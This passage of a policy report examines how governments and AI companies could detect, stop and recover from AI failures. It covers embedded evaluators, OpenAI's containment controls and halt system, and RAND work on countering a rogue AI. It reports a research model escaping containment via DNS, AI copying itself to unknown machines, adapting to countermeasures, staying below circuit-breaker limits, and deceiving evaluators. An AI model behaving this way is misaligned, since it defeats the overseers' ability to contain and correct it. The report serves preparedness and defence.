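| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | Not yet: the Force is designing a reporting process for companies |
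| Regular government interviews with developers' staff | No public programme |
| Formal plans for specific AI emergencies | No published federal plan |
| A clear division of responsibility between agencies | Not met |

The most progress has come from the companies and from a task force that the President created after the summer's incidents. A new president could abolish the task force, and a company could end its evaluators' access.

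### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes. Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing this. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced on 15 October 2026 that six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

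OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore could not check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR was still free to criticise the company, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

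Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, but it does not apply to a government that can keep secrets. Officials could ask for the full version of each report if they had staff with the security clearance and knowledge to use it.

Embedded evaluators would be valuable in an emergency because they already know the models, the staff and the records. Preparing for METR's scrutiny led Anthropic to discover an intrusion that its own review had missed. But METR can only publish or persuade, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR is also small and works inside both companies, so a crisis that affected both at once would stretch it.

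### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The most encouraging recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

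The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

The United States also briefed Britain. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. Other governments and companies therefore did not have to rely only on the claims of two AI developers.

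Governments could respond well to a flaw in a cryptographic algorithm partly because they have employed expert cryptographers for decades. The NSA and its British counterpart have secure computers, cleared staff and established channels for sharing secrets. They could also test whether the reported flaw is real, because a flaw in an algorithm is the same whoever examines it. No comparable test can show that a model that has deceived its evaluators is now safe. Few governments have as much expertise in how frontier models behave as they have in cryptography.

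The case was also easier than an emergency would be. The companies came forward voluntarily, no attack was under way, and officials had time to check the finding before the public heard of it. It therefore gives little indication of how the same agencies would cope with a model that was already breaking into hospitals. Both governments also depended on others to find the weakness. The companies told the US government, which then told the UK government. A country that neither the companies nor these governments had told would have learned of the weakness from the news.

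Even this response involved some disagreement. The New York Times reported, in an account carried by Digg, that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, so a third could do the same before most networks have changed their algorithms.

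## Could a failing AI system be stopped, and the damage repaired?

How hard it would be to stop a failing AI system depends mainly on who controls the computers it runs on.

| Where the model runs | What stopping it means | Who can do it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own service | Refusing every request to the model | The developer | The work of everyone who uses the service |
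| Inside other companies' products | Cutting off the products, or switching them to another model | The developer, cloud companies that resell access, each customer | Every product without a substitute |
| On any computer, from downloaded weights | Removing public copies and pursuing harmful users one by one | Hosting sites, cloud companies and police, though none can reach every copy | Legitimate work, including cyber defence |
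| On computers nobody has located | Finding every copy, or cutting off the networks and power they need | Nobody, reliably | Possibly hospitals, banks and anything else that shares those networks |

### A model served by one company

A developer can stop a model that runs on its own machines by refusing to process requests, as Anthropic did after the export order of June 2026.

OpenAI had more trouble with models still in development. After the Hugging Face breach, it immediately halted research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company's largest planned training run was still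 on hold.

OpenAI also set itself time limits. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

The new controls failed a month later. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline sent messages to a public chatbot through DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since tightening its security. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged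 it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. This model was only working on a research question, but an agent that broke into a new organisation every ten minutes would have reached 15 more in that time.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. TechSpot reported that work would resume only after the company had confirmed that its fixes worked and tested the system further against simulated attacks. OpenAI also abandoned the training run that had produced the escaped model.

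In November OpenAI announced a central halt system for its research computers. The company's *Control Room* promises to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software checks whether a job still has permission to run each time the job requests more output from a model. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If the halt system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI says that its public service is more centralised and that it can already take models offline there in an emergency.

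The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff need another 30 to decide, the switch accounts for less than 1% of the total delay. OpenAI has tried to shorten the earlier steps by automating some decisions. The company now trains models offline and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Neither measure would stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computer, because that copy would run without checking for permission from OpenAI's software.

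### A model inside other companies' products

Many companies build products on a model they do not own. A hospital's booking software and a bank's fraud checks might depend on the same model without either institution knowing. The developer could cut off all these products at once, but it would often do less damage by moving customers to an earlier version, or by letting the model answer questions while blocking it from taking actions. Moving customers to an earlier version works only if that version lacks the fault and their software can use it. Where cloud companies run the model for their own customers, the developer would also need those companies' help.

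A faulty software update in 2024 suggests how repair might go. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Most could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete a file by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would take about 1,000 years of full-time work. CrowdStrike took ten days to get about 99% of its Windows software back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

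A developer could correct a hosted AI model more easily than software installed on millions of separate machines, because the model runs in a few data centres. But if an agent had sent payments, changed medical records or rewritten software, switching it off would not undo those actions. Each customer would have to work out which actions were wrong and reverse them, so good logs would matter as much for repair as for the investigation.

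### An open-weight model

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model everywhere. A hosting site can delete its copy, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which would affect many users because the largest models need expensive processors. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify such models with little oversight, so investigators might not recognise the version that caused the harm.

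Responders would have to focus on the people misusing the model and on whatever it was attacking. Police could seize a criminal's machines, and software companies could fix the flaws the model was exploiting. If the model itself were malfunctioning, its developer could warn users and publish a corrected version, but could not make them install it.

A blanket ban would also harm defenders such as Hugging Face, whose staff relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July attack. If a government ordered every cloud company to block such a model during an emergency, victims could lose the tool they were using to recover.

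### A system on computers nobody has located

If a model copied itself to unknown machines, responders would have to find the copies before they could order anyone to disconnect them. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential, but think they may not be enough against such a system. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, agree in advance when to escalate an incident, and practise doing so. They also want governments to track computing resources, which could narrow the search. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

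*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines what options might remain if that search failed. It covers only the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose three options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and quickly.

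The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. Even then, a data centre's walls might protect the computers inside while the power grid failed. People could lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

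Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it would also disrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services and industrial equipment. No single switch could do it, because traffic passes through more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private networks, many of them outside American control. Disabling the internet's address system would cause widespread disruption, but stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the address system at all. A shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI in place, and responders would have to remove them without using the internet.

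The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. One type would multiply to use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and another would find and delete copies of that system. Vermeer considers both speculative. A tool able to spread through the world's computers could also escape control, and it might damage the systems it was meant to protect.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should put most effort into preventing such a situation. If responders know where a system is running, cutting power to a data centre or even a whole region would do far less damage than any of the three options. Early detection is valuable partly because it keeps those smaller measures available.

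### Automatic brakes and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes two approaches to containment, depending on whether the AI is resisting. In an accidental loss of control, automated systems might trigger one another faster than people can follow, and separating them would end the problem. He recommends circuit breakers for this, meaning automatic halts that people can quickly reset. An adversarial AI would adapt to each countermeasure, so officials would need to take increasingly severe steps, with more senior approval for each one, and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

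Stock markets have used automatic halts for decades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by about 9%. The rules at the time halted the whole market only after a 10% fall, but a five-second automatic pause in a Chicago futures market helped stop the slide. The index recovered most of its loss within the hour.

American regulators later lowered the threshold. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as covid-19 spread, without anyone having to debate whether to act while prices were collapsing.

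Badly chosen rules can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that traders rushed to sell before the market closed. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rules.

An AI circuit breaker would be harder to design because AI has no public measure equivalent to a share index. A company could instead limit how many payments an agent makes in a minute, how many new machines it contacts or how much data it sends out. This would work better against accidents than attacks, since an AI with access to the limits could stay just below them. A breaker that fails should also cut the connection, as Gruetzemacher recommends and as OpenAI's halt system does.

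Gruetzemacher groups containment measures by the damage they would cause:

- Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre, for example by isolating one system.
- Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, such as a national network or a large share of cloud computing.
- Class 2 measures shut down power or other essential systems across wide areas, and could harm billions of people.

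He suggests that officials take a more drastic measure once the incident has caused roughly as much damage as the measure would. This would prevent overreaction, but waiting that long could be a serious mistake in a fast-moving incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident has caused $10 million of damage, the total doubles every hour, and a network shutdown would cost $10 billion. The damage would reach $10 billion after about ten hours, and the country would then pay for both the incident and the shutdown. Officials should instead compare the cost of a shutdown with the further damage it would prevent, even though they could only estimate that damage.

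They might also have to choose between the two approaches before knowing whether the AI was resisting. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification, and finding the cause can take weeks, as it did with Anthropic's break-ins. A sensible compromise would be to trigger the circuit breaker first but not reset it until investigators had looked for signs of resistance.

Containment alone does not remove the threat, because an adversarial AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restart when officials restore the network. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a stage before recovery, called threat neutralisation. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. In the worst case, replacing the affected equipment might be the only way to be nearly certain that the threat is gone.

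Much of his framework concerns resilience, or preparation that limits the damage. Some of these preparations would keep containment physically possible, for example by giving power stations manual shutdown controls that no software can override. The rest would help people survive a shutdown, through food reserves, medical supplies and backup power. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew it would not leave people without food or medicine.

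Gruetzemacher considers this politically easier than slowing AI development, which is plausible because food reserves and backup power help in other disasters too. But he points out that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and that it is unclear which organisation could run such a large programme.

### Working without the system

While engineers repaired an AI system, the organisations that relied on it would need another way to work. A hospital could keep printed patient lists and staff who can schedule operations without software. A bank could switch to a simpler payment system that handles only wages and essential purchases. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

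Manual controls helped Ukraine's electricity companies recover from a cyberattack in December 2015. Hackers remotely cut power to about 225,000 customers, and staff restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. More automated companies might have found it harder to restore power.

Manual fallbacks disappear if nobody maintains them. A company that replaces its schedulers with an AI agent saves money partly by no longer employing people who can do the job. Regulators could require hospitals, banks and power companies to work without their AI systems for a day each year. The exercise would cost money and inconvenience customers, but it would reveal which tasks staff could no longer do themselves.

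### Who would pay?

Those harmed by a large failure might struggle to recover their losses. After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta sued CrowdStrike for $500 million in losses, but CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that its contract with Delta limited any payment to less than $10 million. A company that has no contract with the developer, such as one hacked by a stranger's AI agent, avoids that limit but usually has to prove that the developer was negligent.

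The European Union is making some claims easier. Its new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person would have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The rules cover only individuals, so they would not help an airline or a hospital recover lost income.

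Insurance against AI-related losses is also becoming less certain. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some insurers do sell cover designed for AI, as Munich Re has since 2018.

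Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total loss is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be close to that, and an insurer can plan for it. If every company relies on the same model and they all fail together, the expected total is still $100 million, but there is now a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. An insurer would have to keep far more money in reserve or refuse to cover them.

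The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The companies' liability ends there, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, and reactor owners have never had to make the additional contributions.

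A similar scheme for AI might require five frontier developers to promise $3 billion each to a $15 billion fund. Victims could receive money without waiting for years of lawsuits, and each developer would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. The main objection is that limiting liability passes the cost of the worst disasters to the public, and so weakens the incentive to prevent them. Congress could reduce this problem by removing the limit for companies that hid warnings or ignored safety rules.

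The federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002, is a more direct government backstop. After a large attack, the government pays 80% of insurers' losses above a set amount. The programme covers only events that the Treasury Secretary certifies as acts of terrorism, so an AI malfunction would not qualify.

Extending either scheme to AI would require new legislation. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 types of legal and policy measures. The experts doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and the findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely soon. The survey predates the 2026 incidents, which may have changed some minds.

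A fund paid for by developers would also need a rule for open-weight models. The person who misused one might be unknown or unable to pay, and the developer might be abroad. Unless the fund covered failures that no one could trace to a contributing company, the victims would depend on their own insurance or on government aid.

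## How can governments prepare for a failure they cannot predict?

No AI system has yet caused harm on a national scale, so governments have no real response to learn from. Some have rehearsed invented crises instead. They can also rank AI alongside other national risks, or work out which abilities would help in many kinds of failure.

### Exercises with senior officials

In a table-top exercise, officials talk through their decisions as a simulated crisis unfolds. RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

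*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND's European arm ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional model called FlowGPT. The cabinet had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Halfway through, a competitor's open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. The cabinet could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this would not help against the new model because anyone could download it.

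Officials spent much of the time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary run of cyberattacks. They could not independently check what the developer told them about its model. They lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their hospitals, power grids and government systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first. Negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help. Afterwards, they wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident counts as a national crisis.

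RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise was more extreme. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs that began in spring 2025. Players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

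The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so the players looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

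They also doubted that the government could shut down the dangerous machines, because they did not know which systems were vulnerable and many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers. When they wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, the best they could find was the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers whole industries.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest published set of runs in the series, ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' top request was for better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

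Other exercises have also involved uncertainty about the cause. In April 2025, participants in a Washington simulation had to respond to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI developer. One participant, Peter Huang, said "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

Events in 2026 support two of these findings. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it did not know whose model had attacked it, and US authorities relied on Anthropic to explain what its models had done to government websites.

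### What became of the first federal playbook

The US government's own exercises began with a narrower problem, a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. They looked for ways to share information and coordinate their response to such an attack, and CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook. A second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

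CISA published the playbook in January 2025 and said that about 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. The playbook is useful for exchanging warnings but does not include a plan for stopping a model.

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the unit behind it later lost the contractors it relied on for much of its daily work, including writing memos and arranging meetings. A playbook goes out of date quickly if nobody maintains its contacts. Anthropic was still warning government agencies one by one in October 2026, so the playbook had apparently not given companies a single place to send such warnings.

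Other governments have run exercises. *AI & Cyber* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes a crisis exercise for the Paris AI summit of 11 February 2025. That spring, the office that supports Canada's prime minister co-hosted a day of scenarios with CIGI, a Canadian think tank, which led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Much of this work consisted of educating members of Congress. OpenAI said that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends more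 practical preparation through drills in detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting a control incident.

### Why a simulation is weak evidence

An official who recommends shutting down a network in a two-hour game does not have to deal with hospitals losing their connection. In a real crisis, the same person might hesitate, or act more rashly after two nights without sleep. The players also cannot represent a whole government. Only 17 of the 50 players in the robot insurgency runs were current or former officials. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one had government experience.

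The designers also decide what the players know. In the robot insurgency exercise, the players received a confirmed explanation of the attack after one game week, which real investigators might not manage. These games also usually begin with a briefing, so they skip the stage when warnings have to reach decision-makers. That stage went worst in 2026, when OpenAI staff saw worrying signs for weeks without getting them to someone who could act on them. A cabinet-level exercise would not reveal such a problem.

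The results mostly list what the players wanted. People who cannot tell who attacked them will naturally ask for a better way to find out, but the game does not show that a better way is possible or that it would change the outcome. Smith and colleagues propose further runs in which some players can identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the originals would be closer to an experiment.

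Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible AI futures, over four years. Races between AI developers repeatedly destabilised the simulated world. Forty-three sessions provide more evidence than one, but they share a basic design, so a recurring pattern may come from the rules of the game. Girven, writing about RAND's series, describes its goal as preparedness rather than prediction, which is a reasonable standard for judging it.

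Exercises can reveal faults in a plan. In *Train as you fight*, a commentary on government cybersecurity, West and Gologorsky (2026) report that exercises identified people inside and outside their organisation whom the written procedures had left out. They also recommend checking that the emergency contact list for staff is up to date, and measuring performance over time. Their example is an analyst who scores 50% on a technical task in four hours and 75% on a similar task in three hours about a month later.

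A government could test its response to an AI failure with unannounced drills. An official could call a developer on a Sunday night, prove who they are, and ask the developer to stop a harmless test program on a rented computer. The government would time each step and check at the next drill whether the times had improved. A live test like this might also have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before a model escaped in September 2026.

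Governments do not always fix the faults that exercises reveal. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic in Britain. Officials concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and made 22 recommendations. By June 2020, several months into the covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed eight of them.

### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

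Britain rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus because that threat topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020. A risk register ranks threats by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Britain keeps a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an external one. The latest published version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), covers 95 risks, up from 89 the year before, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*.

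For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the assessment period. For a deliberate attack, they combine judgements about the attackers' intent, their abilities and the target's weaknesses into a single percentage, which lets them compare attacks with floods and diseases. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page gives the scores:

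| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic |

A threat must pass a test to enter the assessment. An earlier version of the rule, in a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), required a credible possibility of the event happening within two years. This generally meant a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had the intent and ability to strike and that the country was vulnerable. Professional Security explains that the government has since extended the horizon to five years for risks that nobody causes deliberately.

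Mengesha and colleagues argue that the time limit and the likelihood floor exclude the kind of new and highly uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. The time limit is the more serious obstacle, because the floor of 1 in 100,000 is very low and they acknowledge that some forecasts put severe AI risks well above it. But officials need evidence to support a likelihood estimate, and experts disagree widely about when AI will reach dangerous abilities. Officials could include criminal use of AI in the assessment based on evidence about the criminals' intentions, but they can't do this for a model that malfunctions or escapes, because there is no attacker to assess.

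The scoring also hides differences between unlikely events. Every risk with less than a 0.2% chance of happening over five years gets a likelihood score of 1. A risk right at the floor, with about a 0.005% chance, would therefore get the same score as one almost 40 times more likely.

The covid-19 pandemic exposed another weakness in UK planning. The Cabinet Office says planners had assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would overlap considerably with plans for other respiratory diseases. But the plans did not account for spread by people without symptoms. In its 2025 resilience plan, the government admitted that it had not been as prepared as it should have been.

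The register had correctly ranked a pandemic as the top risk, but the government prepared in too much detail for one version of it. It has since adopted a more general pandemic scenario, although the Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained that the numbers in the 2023 register still looked too closely based on influenza. A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might correctly expect a failure and plan to have the developer switch off the model, but that plan would not work for an open-weight model, which no company can switch off.

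British emergency planning is coming to rely less on single scenarios. According to Professional Security, the National Risk Register now describes itself as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning, and the government updates it several times a year. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that stockpiles and expert response teams can protect people in any emergency. In 2026 the government also assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues see this assessment as the natural place to plan for AI failures, but it lacks AI scenarios to test those capabilities against.

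### Planning around capabilities

Capability-based planning means identifying abilities that would help in many possible emergencies. American defence and homeland security planners have used it for years. In 2007 the US government based a list of national capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, but 12 of them involved terrorism, so the list favoured abilities useful against terrorists. Mengesha and colleagues designed a four-step method for AI that makes this kind of bias easier to see.

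The researchers choose scenarios from four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class, they ask three questions, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether a few actors hold the dangerous ability or many do, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each combination, choosing the most severe if several fit. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere refers to 28 and 29.

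**List the capabilities.** The full list has 65, each pairing an action with a target.

**Rate every capability in every scenario.** Raters begin with three yes-or-no tests, which the paper calls gates:

- *Applicable:* does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable:* could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- *Necessary:* would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

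They then score effectiveness (E) and externalities (X) from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no visible difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities are the harm done by the response itself, ranging from financial and operational costs alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

Under the "no-regret" rule, a government would count the scenarios in which a capability is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. It would then give priority to the capabilities with the highest counts. The deployable test does not affect the count, but it shows which capabilities the government must prepare in advance.

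The table applies the rule to an invented example with three capabilities and four scenarios. A tick means that the scenario counts.

| Capability | A model copies itself to rented computers | A faulty model disrupts hospitals | Criminals attack banks with an open-weight model | An AI-designed virus spreads | No-regret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the right agencies and companies together within an hour | E2, X1 ✓ | E2, X1 ✓ | E2, X1 ✓ | E2, X1 ✓ | 4 |
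| Order a cloud company to shut down machines | E3, X2 ✓ | E2, X3 ✗ | E2, X2 ✓ | Not applicable | 2 |
| Detect new diseases early | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | E3, X1 ✓ | 1 |

The shutdown order fails in the hospital scenario because it would also stop systems that still work. Coordination ranks first because it helps a little in every scenario. A stricter rule might count only the scenarios in which a capability changes the course of the crisis (an effectiveness of 3). Coordination would then score 0, and the shutdown order and disease detection would score 1 each. Because the ranking depends on the rule, officials should choose the rule openly.

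### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities in their pilot. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule they used. The researchers recommend two inexpensive steps for governments, which are to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check their working relationships with AI companies and allies.

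The stricter rule changed the ranking of capabilities, as in the invented example. Containing a deployed AI system was decisive in 32% of scenarios, the highest share of any capability, while mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4%. Coordination is a good place to start, but a government that stopped there would often lack the capability that could end the crisis.

Four of the five rules the researchers compared require an effectiveness of at least 2, so some agreement between their rankings is unsurprising. The only rule with a higher standard changed the order. The researchers were encouraged that most rules gave similar rankings, because a government could then act before deciding how much risk to accept, but the agreement is weaker support for this than it seems.

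Governments looked least able to improvise in the loss-of-control scenarios. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The two smaller gaps are consistent with the experience that health agencies and cyber teams already have.

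The finding that some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once is probably too strict. Taken literally, it implies that a government with 11 of those 12 would fail as surely as one with none, but a government that could not identify an escaped model might still protect its hospitals and save lives.

Other experts might well give different ratings, and the researchers admit that the ratings are informed guesses where no government has ever acted. A full version would need several experts to rate 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but say that someone must first check the models' ratings against expert judgement.

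### Does ignoring probability waste money?

One objection to this method is that it treats remote and likely events as equally important. The pilot strengthens the objection because the researchers chose scenarios for their variety and preferred severe ones. Leaving out probabilities also doesn't remove the need to weigh scenarios, because the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden form of weighting, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a library contains ten scenarios about escaped models and two about faulty software, abilities that help against escaped models will get higher counts.

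Suppose the virus in the invented table has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and each other scenario has a 1% chance. The scenarios in which coordination helps then have a combined chance of 8%, compared with 5% for disease detection and 2% for the shutdown order. Disease detection now ranks above the shutdown order. Coordination stays first whatever the probabilities are, because it helps in every scenario. Officials can therefore choose it without a forecast, but they need at least rough probabilities to choose between the other two.

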